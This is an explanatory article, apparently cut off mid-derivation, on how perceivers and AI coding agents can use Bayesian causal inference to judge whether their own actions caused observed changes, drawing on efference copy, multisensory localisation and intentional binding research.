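# How an agent can judge whether its own action caused what it observes: Bayesian causal inference from perception to AI agents

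## The problem of recognising one's own effects

An agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, observes some changes that its own actions caused and others that would have happened anyway, and its observations rarely show which are which. Since the nineteenth century, physiologists and psychologists have studied how people and animals tell the two apart, mostly for movements of the eyes and limbs. Software agents, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits documents on a computer, now face a version of the same problem.

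Eye movement is the classic example from the body. Human eyes jump to a new position several times a second. Each jump, called a saccade, slides the image of the surroundings across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The person still sees the room as stationary, although a camera moving the same way would record a lurching scene.

A coding agent might run a command to tidy the layout of some source files, then open one and find text that differs from what it read a minute earlier. The command may have changed it, but so may an earlier edit by the agent, a person with the same folder open, or a second agent working there. Such outside changes are common. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that users had changed the repository, the project's shared store of code, in 59.0% of them. It also tested the effect of inserting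 conflicting edits into an agent's working code without a message. The share of tasks solved fell for all four models tested this way, by between 1.0 and 9.5 percentage points. This test measures how well agents cope with an outside edit, but not whether they can tell who made it.

Developers already write instructions that assume an agent can answer that question. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of the company's earlier coding models, recommends a prompt that requires the model to stop immediately and consult the user if it notices "unexpected changes that you didn't make". An agent can follow this rule only if it can tell which changes it didn't make.

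### Helmholtz's answer for the eye

Pressing gently on one eyeball makes the room seem to jump, as Scientific American's *Stability of the Visual World* points out. The image slides across the retina much as it does in a saccade, but in a saccade the world seems still. The receptors in the retina can't account for the difference, because sensory receptors do not distinguish input caused by an animal's own movement from input caused by the environment, as *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) notes. The two cases differ because in a saccade the brain has sent a command to the eye muscles.

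Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, built his explanation on that command. If the brain knows what movement it has ordered, it can work out how far the image should slide and discount that amount. His best evidence came from people with paralysed eye muscles. When they try to look to the right, the whole scene appears to shift to the right, although the image on the retina has not moved. This makes sense if the brain relies on the order it gave. It assumes that the eye has turned, and because the image has stayed in place, it concludes that the scene has moved with the gaze.

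According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), Helmholtz was mainly concerned with how people judge the direction of their gaze, and the explanation of visual stability follows from his evidence. Textbooks usually credit him with the full theory of visual stability. Charles Bell, Jan Purkyně and others had used the same idea in the 1820s. Its modern name, "efference copy", dates from 1950, when Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the sensations the movement will produce.

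The prediction itself needs some stored knowledge of how commands turn into sensations. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, call this a forward model. It takes the efference copy as input and gives the expected sensation as output. Write *u* for the copied command, *f* for the forward model and *s* for the sensation that actually arrives. The prediction is *f*(*u*), and what remains after subtraction is

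*e* = *s* − *f*(*u*).

According to the comparator model, an event feels self-caused if it matches this prediction (*e* = 0) and external otherwise. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) states the rule in this form, then raises objections that can't be assessed without the experimental evidence.

For the eye the arithmetic is easy. Count rightward as positive. A turn of 10 degrees to the right should shift the image by −10 degrees, so *f*(*u*) = −*u*, and the remainder is simply the command plus the image shift. In the ordinary case that gives 10 − 10 = 0, and the world looks still. The same sum, with 10 degrees as a round number throughout, covers the stranger cases:

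| Case | Command | Image shift | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary saccade | +10 | −10 | 0 | Scene looks still |
| Finger pushes the eye | 0 | −10 | −10 | Scene jumps |
| Paralysed eye, attempted saccade | +10 | 0 | +10 | Scene shifts the way the person tried to look |
| Afterimage in the dark | +10 | 0 | +10 | Afterimage travels with the gaze |
| Fly with its head turned upside down | +10 | +10 | +20 | Fly circles without stopping |

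Von Holst and Mittelstaedt experimented on flies, which turn to follow a moving scene but not when their own turning makes the scene move. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction of visual flow. As soon as the fly began to turn, it went round and round. If the reflex simply switched off during voluntary movement, the fly would not have circled. The result fits a signed prediction instead, because the efference copy now added to the reversed visual signal rather than cancelling it.

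Afterimages, the shapes that linger after a bright flash, show how accurately the brain predicts the effects of eye movements. An afterimage stays fixed on the retina, so any movement a person sees in it must come from the brain's estimate of how the eye moved. *The ghosts we see*, from the Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence, describes an experiment by Richard Schweitzer and colleagues there. Participants sat in complete darkness, looked at a flash, moved their eyes to a second light and then reported whether the afterimage lay to the left or right of a brief probe light. On average the afterimage appeared to move 94% as far as the eye had, so the prediction was close but consistently a little short. Misleading visual feedback after the eye movement did not change this, which suggests that the brain predicts the movement from the motor command rather than correcting for it afterwards.

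The comparison also works when the eye and the scene both move. If the command is +10 degrees and the image shifts by −7, the sum leaves a remainder of +3, so the scene has moved 3 degrees while the eye was turning. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt intended the comparison to divide a sensation into a part that the animal produced (reafference) and a part that the world produced (exafference).

### Fact, sense and judgement

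People don't feel responsible for the stillness of a room, so vision is a poor guide to what they experience when they act. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three things that do not always agree. The fact of agency is who did what. The sense of agency is the experience of having caused an event by one's own action. The judgement of agency is a person's belief about who caused the event, which may draw on that experience and on anything else they know. Someone who was alone in the room when a vase broke has good reason to conclude that they knocked it over, regardless of what they felt. A court may also find a defendant guilty despite the defendant's own report.

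Both the sense and the judgement can produce false positives, in which an agent attributes to itself something it did not do or cause, and false negatives, in which it fails to attribute to itself something it did or caused.

Psychologists have produced false positives in the laboratory. In Daniel Wegner and colleagues' "helping hands" experiment, which Synofzik and colleagues describe, another person's hands appeared where the participant's own would normally be, and the participant heard an instruction before each movement. Participants reported a strong feeling of agency over the movements even though their own arms stayed still. Some people with schizophrenia experience false negatives in the form of delusions of control, in which their own movements seem to come from an outside force. Blakemore and colleagues quote one patient as saying, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control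 them." They add that in most such cases the movement fits what the patient intended to do.

Other cases are harder to classify. Some kinds of brain damage leave patients with a hand that reaches for nearby objects without their willing it. Patients with "anarchic hand" notice this and disown the movement. Patients with "utilisation behaviour" make similar movements but experience them as intended, and will give a reason if asked. Their experience is a false positive if "I did it" requires an intention, but not if it requires only a movement of one's own body.

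Animals and machines can distinguish the effects of their own actions from other events without having an experience of agency. Crickets distinguish the sounds and air currents they make from external ones, though few people would credit a cricket with a concept of itself as an agent. A software agent likewise needs only to judge correctly what it did, whether or not it has any experience of doing things. In people, the sense of agency is hard to observe directly, so researchers often use indirect measures such as intentional binding, the finding that people judge a voluntary action and its outcome to be closer together in time than they were.

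### Authorship and effect

An agent that says "I caused that" claims both that it performed the action (authorship) and that the action produced the observed change (effect). *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* includes both in its definition of the sense of agency, as the experience of being the cause of "one's own actions and their consequences". Suppose a woman opens a window to cool a stuffy room, and the room cools. She has no doubt that she opened the window, but she could be wrong about what cooled the room, because a cloud may have covered the sun at the same moment. The participants with the helping hands were instead wrong about authorship, since the arms that moved were not theirs.

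The probability of the whole attribution is a product:

P(own action caused the change) = P(agent performed the action) × P(action caused the change, given that the agent performed it).

Suppose an agent is 50% sure that it ran the tidying command, and 90% sure that the command, if it ran, altered the file. The probability that the agent altered the file this way is then 0.45. It would also be 0.45 if the agent were 90% sure it ran the command and 50% sure of the command's effect. In the first case the agent needs a better record of what it has done, but in the second it needs to know what the command does or what else was going on at the time, which a record of its own behaviour can't show. Almost any claim about how well an agent recognises its own effects therefore has to distinguish doubt about whether it acted from doubt about what the action did.

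The comparator model combines two questions, whether the agent acted and whether its action caused what it senses. The efference copy exists only if the brain issued a command, so it is evidence about authorship, while the match between prediction and sensation is evidence about the effect. The model outputs only the difference between the predicted and actual sensation. This works well enough for eye movements, where the result follows the command within a fraction of a second and nobody else can move the eye without touching it.

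### What an AI agent has to go on

A language model produces text and nothing more. For it to act, another program must carry out what the text specifies. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex, as a loop: the program calls the model, performs the file reads, edits and tool calls that the model's output indicates, and continues until the task is complete or the user cancels it. An agent's outputs are the texts the model generates, including its commands. Its observations are what comes back: the contents of a file, an error message, the result of a test, a message from the user. Tan and colleagues write the history up to step *t* as a sequence of pairs,

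*H*ₜ = ((*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)),

where each *a* is an action and each *o* the observation that follows it.

The action log is the agent's accessible record of its own outputs. It may consist of earlier steps still in the model's context window (the text it can take in at one time), notes in memory files, or a stored history of tool calls. Ideally, it contains every action *a* in the sequence. An entry in a reliable log is strong evidence that the agent issued a command, but it does not establish the command's effect. The command may have failed, had nothing to change, or finished just before a colleague saved a different version of the file.

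An agent's record of its own actions is often incomplete. Long sessions outgrow the context window, and OpenAI offers a "compaction" step that replaces a long history with a shorter one meant to preserve the important parts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps snapshots of files so that users can undo its changes. The snapshots cover edits made with its file-editing tools but not changes made through shell commands, and they usually miss edits by the helper agents it launches. These snapshots are not the text that the model reads, but an agent that relied only on such a record would find changes on the disk that it had made but not recorded, and it could easily take them for someone else's.

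### Weighing the explanations

When neither link is certain, the agent can use Bayes' rule to weigh the possible explanations. In the example of the file that changed after the tidying command, we assume for simplicity that either the agent's command or an external cause changed the file, but not both. An external cause is anything other than the agent's own action, such as a user or another copy of the same agent. We also assume that, in this project, such commands cause 60% of the changes that appear just after them. This 0.6 is the own-action prior, the probability that the agent's own action caused the change, before the agent looks at the details.

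Now the agent looks, and sees that only the spacing has changed. When the tidying command changes a file, the result looks like this 90% of the time. When a person edits a file, it looks like this 10% of the time. These two numbers are the likelihoods: the probability of the evidence under each explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, which gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

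P(own command | only spacing changed) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93.

If the agent had found a different change, such as a renamed function, the likelihoods would have been 0.1 and 0.9 and the posterior about 0.14. The posterior also depends on the prior. In a busy folder where only 10% of such changes come from the agent's command, the same change of spacing gives a posterior of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. A comparator alone would return the same match in both folders, because it has no term for how often other causes act or how well they would explain what the agent sees.

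Researchers call this kind of reasoning causal inference, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the core computation behind the sense of agency as a form of causal inference. The phrase has two meanings. In statistics, it means estimating how much changing one variable changes another, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure, usually with data from many cases. In perception research, a causal inference model is a Bayesian model that compares hypotheses about which source or sources produced the signals present on one occasion. Statistical estimates can supply some of the numbers for such a model, such as how often the tidying command changes only spacing, but they don't establish what happened to this file.

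## Deciding whether two signals come from one source

The likelihoods in the example of the tidied file, 0.9 and 0.1, were assumed. Perception research has a similar problem in which the likelihoods follow from quantities an experimenter can measure. A person sees a flash and hears a beep at the same moment. One event may have produced both, or they may be unrelated, and the person's judgment about this affects where the beep seems to come from. When a ventriloquist moves a puppet's mouth in time with their own speech, the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet.

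Older models of how people combine sight and hearing assumed that both signals came from one source. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, describe the standard version, which averages the two senses' estimates and gives more weight to the less noisy one. This "forced fusion" works well if the two signals share a source. But if a dog barks on the left while a bus passes on the right, it gives a position between them, which is wrong for both. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, added the missing step of working out how probable it is that the signals share a source.

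### The two structures

Positions in the model are angles along a horizontal line, with straight ahead as zero. The observer senses the flash at position *x*ᵥ and the beep at position *x*ₐ. Both are noisy measurements of the true positions, which the observer can't access directly.

If there is one source (*C* = 1), its position *s* comes from a normal distribution centred straight ahead, with standard deviation σₚ. This spatial prior reflects an expectation that things tend to happen in front of us. Vision and hearing each add independent, normally distributed noise to the position, with standard deviations σᵥ and σₐ. If there are two sources (*C* = 2), their positions *s*ᵥ and *s*ₐ are separate draws from the same spatial prior, and the senses add noise in the same way.

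The observer doesn't know *s*, so the likelihood of one source has to cover every position that the source might have had. For each candidate position, we multiply the density of a source being there by the densities of sensing *x*ᵥ and *x*ₐ from there, then integrate over all positions. Writing N(*x*; *m*, σ²) for the normal density of *x* with mean *m* and variance σ²,

*L*₁ = P(*x*ᵥ, *x*ₐ | *C* = 1) = ∫ N(*x*ᵥ; *s*, σᵥ²) N(*x*ₐ; *s*, σₐ²) N(*s*; 0, σₚ²) d*s*.

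All three factors are normal, so the integral has an exact solution:

*L*₁ = exp{ −[(*x*ᵥ − *x*ₐ)²σₚ² + *x*ᵥ²σₐ² + *x*ₐ²σᵥ²] / 2*D* } / (2π√*D*), where *D* = σᵥ²σₐ² + σᵥ²σₚ² + σₐ²σₚ².

With two sources the signals are independent, so the likelihood is a product of two integrals, one for each sense:

*L*₂ = P(*x*ᵥ, *x*ₐ | *C* = 2) = exp{ −*x*ᵥ² / 2(σᵥ² + σₚ²) − *x*ₐ² / 2(σₐ² + σₚ²) } / (2π√*E*), where *E* = (σᵥ² + σₚ²)(σₐ² + σₚ²).

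*L*₁ drops as the two signals move apart, because its formula contains the squared distance between them. *L*₂ has no such term, because two unrelated sources can be any distance from each other.

Let *q* be the common-cause prior, the probability of one source before the observer considers these particular signals. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of a common cause:

*w* = *qL*₁ / (*qL*₁ + (1 − *q*)*L*₂).

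The observer still has to say where the beep came from. Under each structure the best estimate is an average weighted by reliability (one divided by the variance), in which the spatial prior counts as an extra signal at zero:

one source: *ŝ*₁ = (*x*ᵥ/σᵥ² + *x*ₐ/σₐ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₐ² + 1/σₚ²)

two sources: *ŝ*₂ = (*x*ₐ/σₐ²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σₚ²).

The final estimate is *ŝ* = *wŝ*₁ + (1 − *w*)*ŝ*₂. This average is the mean of the posterior distribution over positions, so it has the smallest expected squared error. The way it combines *x*ᵥ and *x*ₐ varies with their values, because *w* depends on both.

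### A worked example

Körding and colleagues estimated the four parameters from people's responses: σᵥ = 2.14 degrees, σₐ = 9.2 degrees, σₚ = 12.3 degrees and *q* = 0.28. The variances are 4.58, 84.64 and 151.29, so √*D* = 117.84 and √*E* = 191.77.

Suppose the observer senses the flash straight ahead and the beep 5 degrees to the right. With *x*ᵥ = 0, most of the terms vanish:

*L*₁ = exp(−25 × 155.87 / 27,771) / (2π × 117.84) = 0.869 / 740.4 = 0.001174

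*L*₂ = exp(−25 / 471.86) / (2π × 191.77) = 0.948 / 1,204.9 = 0.000787

*w* = (0.28 × 0.001174) / (0.28 × 0.001174 + 0.72 × 0.000787) = 0.000329 / 0.000896 ≈ 0.37.

The evidence favours a common source by about 3 to 2, but the prior favours separate sources by more than that. For a beep sensed 20 degrees away, the same steps go as follows:

*L*₁ = exp(−400 × 155.87 / 27,771) / 740.4 = 0.106 / 740.4 = 0.000143

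*L*₂ = exp(−400 / 471.86) / 1,204.9 = 0.428 / 1,204.9 = 0.000356

*w* = (0.28 × 0.000143) / (0.28 × 0.000143 + 0.72 × 0.000356) = 0.000040 / 0.000296 ≈ 0.14.

Now the position of the beep. With a common source, the precise visual signal dominates, and the estimates are 0.2 degrees for the near beep and 1.0 for the far one. With separate sources only hearing and the spatial prior count, and the estimates are 3.2 and 12.8 degrees. Averaging gives

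near beep: 0.37 × 0.2 + 0.63 × 3.2 ≈ 2.1 degrees

far beep: 0.14 × 1.0 + 0.86 × 12.8 ≈ 11.2 degrees.

The flash therefore makes the near beep seem about a third closer to straight ahead than it otherwise would, and the far beep only about an eighth closer.

Even a perfect match doesn't establish that two signals share a source. If the observer senses both signals straight ahead, *w* is only 0.39. If both appear 10 degrees to the right, *w* rises to 0.44, because sources are less common off to the side and two unrelated ones are less likely to coincide there. A comparator would treat both cases the same, since the distance between the signals is zero in each.

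### The localisation experiment

The estimates came from an experiment with students at the California Institute of Technology. On each trial a participant saw a striped patch, heard a burst of noise through headphones, or both. Each signal lasted 35 milliseconds and came from one of five positions, spaced 5 degrees apart from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right of center. Participants pressed one key to show where they had seen the patch and another to show where they had heard the noise. Twenty people took part, but the researchers excluded one who could barely locate the sounds.

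The experiment had 35 conditions: 25 pairings of a visual and an auditory position, and ten with one signal alone. Körding and colleagues fitted the model only to the pairings, because people may pay attention differently when there is just one signal. The model had four parameters and was fitted to 250 response frequencies (25 pairings, two senses, five keys). It accounted for 97% of their variance (*R*² = 0.97), compared with 56% for forced fusion. When the researchers fitted the model to half of each person's data and used the result to predict the other half, *R*² was 0.96.

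They then fitted several rival models to each participant separately. Two of these, from earlier work by Roach and colleagues and by Bresciani and colleagues, use a prior that makes a pair of positions more probable when the two are close together, without separate hypotheses about sources. In Roach and colleagues' model, the probability of positions far apart stays at or above a fixed minimum, while in Bresciani and colleagues' model it falls towards zero.

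| Model | Log likelihood relative to causal inference (mean ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Causal inference, averaged estimate | 0 |
| Causal inference, most probable position | −11 ± 3 |
| Prior of Roach and colleagues | −18 ± 6 |
| Prior of Bresciani and colleagues | −22 ± 6 |
| Always separate (*q* = 0) | −25 ± 7 |
| Always fuse (*q* = 1) | −311 ± 28 |

These are natural logarithms, so a difference of 18 means a participant's responses were about 66 million times more probable under the causal inference model. Forced fusion fits far worse than any other model. The model that never combines the signals fits only slightly worse than the rival priors, which makes sense given how little the participants combined them. The signals coincided in five of the 25 pairings, or 20%, so a common-cause prior of 0.28 was fairly close to the actual proportion.

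Körding and colleagues expect that value to vary with timing, experience and context, and treat the prior as constant only because their experiment held those things constant. In *Causal inference in sensorimotor integration*, Körding and Tenenbaum fitted a closely related model to another laboratory's data and estimated the prior at 0.57.

In those other data, from Wallace and colleagues, participants pointed to where a sound had come from and reported whether the light and the sound shared a source. When they reported one source, they pointed close to the light. When they reported two, they pointed farther from the light than the sound actually was. This looks at first like evidence against the model, because neither *ŝ*₁ nor *ŝ*₂ includes a shift away from the light.

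The push away from the light is a selection effect. Suppose the light is 5 degrees to the right and the sound is straight ahead. On some trials, noise in hearing shifts the sensed sound to the right, near the light, and the participant reports one source. The trials where participants report two sources are therefore mostly those where noise shifted the sound to the left, so the average response on them is also to the left. Körding and colleagues' model explained 87% of the variance in this bias and 72% of the variance in how often people reported a single source.

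### Averaging or choosing

An observer could also pick the likelier structure and ignore the other one. This is simpler, and it is how people often talk about causes: either the puppet is speaking or it isn't. Two further rules are possible. The observer could pick a structure at random in proportion to its probability, which psychologists call probability matching, or report the single most probable position without settling on a structure. In the worked example, the four rules place the beep as follows:

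| Rule | Beep sensed at 5° | Beep sensed at 20° |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two estimates | 2.1° | 11.2° |
| Use the likelier structure | 3.2° | 12.8° |
| Probability matching | 0.2° on 37% of such trials, otherwise 3.2° | 1.0° on 14% of such trials, otherwise 12.8° |
| Most probable position | 0.3° | 12.8° |

With these parameters, *w* never exceeds 0.39 when the flash is sensed straight ahead, so someone who always picks the likelier structure would never let that flash affect where they judge the sound to be. The comparison is a little unfair because Körding and colleagues chose the parameters to suit averaging, and a fair test would fit them separately for each rule.

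Körding and Tenenbaum compared averaging over the possible structures with picking the likelier one, using data from Wallace and colleagues. Both rules fit the light's average pull on the sound almost equally well. Averaging explained 99% of the variance, and picking the likelier structure explained 98%, with a higher common-cause prior of 0.72. The rules differed more on how much responses varied from trial to trial, where averaging explained 65% of the variance and picking the likelier structure explained none. Someone who fully commits to one source should point very consistently on those trials, but real participants were less consistent. Körding and Tenenbaum still thought that ruling out picking the likelier structure would take a fuller analysis of individual participants.

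In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) had 15 participants each complete 3,000 trials across five tasks. Participants located lights, sounds or one of the two signals in a pair, or judged whether a pair shared a location. Of the three strategies compared, probability matching generally fitted the responses best, averaging was close behind and often level with it, and picking the likelier structure consistently fitted worst. People therefore seem to keep some uncertainty about the source when they respond, but it's unclear whether they blend the one-source and two-source estimates on every trial or switch between them.

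### A related model that includes timing

Sato, Toyoizumi and Aihara published a similar model the same year in *Bayesian Inference Explains Perception of Unity and Ventriloquism Aftereffect* (2007). Their observer also weighs one source against two, but reports the most probable position instead of the mean. They say the mean would give qualitatively similar results. In the table of rival models above, reporting the most probable position fitted Körding and colleagues' data less well, by 11 log units.

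The two models also define a common source differently. In the model by Körding and colleagues, one source has exactly one position. Sato and colleagues let a light and a sound from the same event lie slightly apart, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, as a speaker's voice and moving hands might. They also spread sources evenly over 180 degrees instead of favoring straight ahead. Unrelated signals rarely fall close together by chance over such a wide range, so the common-cause priors used by Sato and colleagues, which include 0.005 in one simulation and 0.2 in another, can't be compared directly with 0.28.

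Sato and colleagues also include time, which matters more for judging the effects of actions. A light and a sound from the same event should arrive close together, whereas unrelated ones can be any interval apart. Because they assume that noise in space and noise in time are independent, they can multiply the common-cause prior by the timing likelihoods. A beep that comes 250 milliseconds after a flash therefore has a lower probability of sharing its source even before the observer considers position, and the flash shifts the beep's perceived position less. Other researchers later adapted this part of the model to actions and their outcomes.

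Sato and colleagues also distinguish between signals that share a place and signals that share an event. A light and a sound at the same spot but far apart in time probably come from different events, yet people will usually say they came from the same place. In the simulations, the observer reports a shared place whenever the two estimated positions lie within a fixed distance of each other, regardless of the probability of a common source.

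The model's observer can also learn by slightly adjusting its calibration of each sense after each pair of signals, based on the gap between the sensed and estimated positions. Sato and colleagues simulated 2,500 pairs with the light always 8 degrees to the right of the sound. Afterwards, the observer placed sounds heard alone further to the right, while its visual calibration had hardly changed. People show the same shift, called the "ventriloquism aftereffect". An observer who wrongly accepts a common source can therefore carry the error into later judgements.

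All these results are simulations of other people's published experiments. Sato and colleagues admit that no single set of parameter values reproduces all of them, so the matches are weaker evidence than predictions made with fixed values would be.

### What a good fit shows about the brain

An *R*² of 0.97 shows that people's responses follow the model's predictions for this task, but neurons may not compute *L*₁ and *L*₂, since a very different mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Ghosh and Butler class the model as normative, meaning that it starts from how an observer should combine signals.

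Parise (2025), in *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception*, simulated a population of simple units that respond when brightness and loudness change together, based on models of motion vision in insects. The units work directly on images and sound, while the Bayesian model needs an experimenter to supply positions in degrees. When Parise simulated the 2007 localisation experiment with these units, their output correlated with the human data at 0.99, slightly better than the Bayesian model. He presents the units as a mechanism that could carry out the Bayesian calculation rather than a rival to it. That seems right, but it means we cannot tell from the localisation data whether anything in the brain corresponds to a common-cause prior.

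Explicit judgements about the source are a harder test of these models. *Scikit-NeuroMSI*, which describes a software package for comparing them, reports that Bayesian and neural network models both did well at locating signals. But when participants had to say whether signals shared a source, the networks matched their answers better than the Bayesian models did at separations below 6 degrees, where the answer is most in doubt.

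The assumption of normal distributions is another weakness. Körding and colleagues assumed constant noise and a normal spatial prior largely because the integrals then have exact solutions. Liu and colleagues estimated both shapes from the data. They found that noise is lowest straight ahead, rises to either side and then levels off, and that the spatial prior has a sharp central peak with broad tails. The conventional version did worse by thousands of points, even on a score that penalises extra parameters. Participants in the newer study could place a cursor almost anywhere on a line. The 2007 study used five response keys, which may have been too coarse to reveal the problem.

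Liu and colleagues also found that noise increased when both senses were in use, by a factor of about 1.1 for vision and 1.6 for hearing. This undermines the common practice of measuring the noise in each sense alone and using those values in the formulas. Their best models still include a comparison between one source and two, so the core of the theory remains intact. Liu and colleagues did not test simpler rules of thumb, such as treating signals as one whenever they seem close enough.

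A good fit also does not show that people are optimal. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* compares models in which people know how noisy their senses are with models in which they can be wrong about it, and finds that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is. If the observer in the worked example took σₐ to be 4.6 degrees instead of 9.2, the posterior for the beep at 20 degrees would fall from 0.14 to about 0.001. The observer would reach this wrong answer despite applying Bayes' rule correctly, because the value of σₐ was wrong.

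Körding and colleagues had anticipated part of this, since they saw no reason for the nervous system to be optimal in general and expected good solutions mainly for problems that matter in everyday life. The model has also worked well with stimuli other than laboratory flashes and beeps. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* reports that a version of it explained 94% of the variance in where people located speech and clearly beat forced fusion. But forced fusion had already failed badly in 2007, so beating it again does little to show which of the better models is right. More recent evidence comes from the brain itself. According to *Unraveling Audiovisual Perception Across Space and Time*, several studies suggest that the posterior parietal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus represent both sensory uncertainty and causal structure.

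I trust the model more as a description of behaviour than as an account of mechanism. Its formulas are also useful regardless of how the brain works, because they give the correct posterior for any observer whose situation meets the model's assumptions.

### More than two signals

With two signals there are two structures, together or apart. Three signals, A, B and C, can all share a source, or any one of them can stand alone while the other two share (three ways), or all three can be separate. That makes five. The counts are known as Bell numbers, and each follows from the earlier ones:

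*B*ₙ₊₁ = Σₖ (*n* choose *k*) *B*ₖ, for *k* from 0 to *n*, with *B*₀ = 1.

Let *B*ₖ be the number of ways to group *k* signals by source. When a new signal joins *n* others, suppose *k* of those *n* do not share its source. There are (*n* choose *k*) ways to pick those *k* signals and *B*ₖ ways to group them among themselves. Multiplying these two numbers and summing over *k* from 0 to *n* gives the number of possible groupings for all *n* + 1 signals. Two signals can be grouped in 2 ways, and each added signal raises the count, to 5, 15, 52, 203, 877, 4,140, 21,147 and, for ten signals, 115,975.

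Every possible grouping of the signals needs a likelihood and a prior. One number, *q*, sets the priors for two signals, but three signals need four numbers and ten need 115,974, so in practice the priors have to come from a rule. Statisticians often use the Chinese restaurant process, which adds signals one at a time. After *n* signals, the next joins an existing group of *k* members with probability *k*/(*n* + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(*n* + α). Setting α to 2.57 reproduces the prior of 0.28 that two signals share a source. For three signals, the probabilities are 0.12 that all share a source, 0.16 for each of the three ways to pair two of them, and 0.41 that all are separate (the figures are rounded).

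The calculation also needs shortcuts. One is to take the signals in order and assign each to the best existing group or to a new one, without revising earlier assignments. For ten signals this takes at most 55 comparisons, but a mistake with the second signal can lead to errors in all the later assignments. Keeping the best few groupings at each step reduces that risk but takes more computation. Another shortcut is to sample groupings at random in proportion to their probability, which works well unless the correct grouping is so improbable that the sampler misses it.

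Often the solution that takes the least computation is to ask a narrower question. If an observer only wants to know which of nine visible objects made a sound, and at most one of them did, there are ten hypotheses instead of 115,975. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) applies the averaging rule to a machine system that has to locate a sound when there are several visual candidates. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* deals with sequences of several flashes and beeps, but treats all the flashes as one stream and all the beeps as another. The observer can then use both the number of events and the time each stream began, but still has only two structures to compare. This greatly reduces the computation, but it rules out the possibility that one beep belongs with the flashes and the next does not.

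## Deciding from timing whether an action caused an outcome

A key press can cause a tone, whereas a flash and a beep that share a source do not cause each other. The tone follows the press after a delay that the person may have learned to expect. Someone judging whether their press caused the tone can therefore compare two hypotheses using the gap between press and tone. The gap should be close to the usual delay if the press caused the tone, but it could be almost anything if something else did.

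*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) turned this comparison into a model to explain the shortened intervals of intentional binding. It adapted an earlier model for lights and sounds by Sato, Toyoizumi and Aihara.

### The clock experiments

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine people watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when an event happened. In the voluntary condition, they pressed a key whenever they liked. In the involuntary condition, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made their right hand twitch. In the sham condition, the same device clicked over a part of the brain where it produced no movement. Each event occurred alone in some blocks of trials and was followed by a tone 250 milliseconds later in others. The difference between a person's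 average errors in the two kinds of block measures how far the pairing shifted the reported time.

When people pressed the key themselves, the press seemed to come 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the perceived interval shrank by 61 ms. When the movement was a twitch, the twitch seemed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the interval grew by 58 ms. In the sham condition both events seemed 7 or 8 ms earlier, and the interval barely changed. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process that binds intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the longer interval after a twitch helps to separate events that the person's own agency could not plausibly link.

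In *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013) made the tone harder to time by playing it against white noise. They set three loudness levels based on each person's hearing threshold and mixed them at random. With the clearest tone, the perceived time of the press shifted 39 ms later and that of the tone 51 ms earlier. With the faintest, the press shifted 32 ms later and the tone 105 ms earlier.

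### The model

The signals from an action and an outcome arrive in the brain at times *τ*ₐ and *τ*ₒ. (The subscript *a* now stands for "action", not "auditory".) Each arrival time is the true time of the event plus a sensory delay and some normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σₐ or σₒ. When an event occurs alone, the model's observer reports its arrival time, so the average of people's errors in this condition gives the delay and the spread gives the noise. Legaspi and Toyoizumi assume that the observer knows how noisy the signals are but not that they arrive late. Observers who knew about the delays would correct for them, and their errors would average zero.

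If the action caused the outcome, the true interval between them has a normal distribution with mean μ (the expected delay) and standard deviation σⱼ (the jitter). Otherwise all pairs of times within a window of length *T* are equally likely:

P(*t*ₐ, *t*ₒ | caused) ≈ N(*t*ₒ − *t*ₐ; μ, σⱼ²) / *T*

P(*t*ₐ, *t*ₒ | not caused) = 1 / *T*².

The observer looks for the most probable pair of true times under each hypothesis. If the action did not cause the outcome, neither signal helps to time the other event, so the best estimate of each event's true time is when its signal arrived.

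If the action did cause the outcome, the signals may still be further apart or closer together than expected. Call the difference *g* = *τ*ₒ − *τ*ₐ − μ. Three things can account for it: an error in the action's signal, an error in the outcome's signal, or an actual delay that differed from the usual one. The most probable explanation splits *g* among the three so as to minimise the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance. Each then takes a share in proportion to its variance. With *V* = σₐ² + σₒ² + σⱼ², the estimates are

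*t̂*ₐ = *τ*ₐ + *g*σₐ² / *V*

*t̂*ₒ = *τ*ₒ − *g*σₒ² / *V*.

The estimated times of the two events move closer together when *g* is positive, which is binding, and further apart when it is negative, which Legaspi and Toyoizumi call repulsion. In both cases, the time estimated from the noisier signal shifts more.

To choose between the hypotheses, the observer compares the heights of the two peaks. Let *p* be the own-action prior. The ratio is

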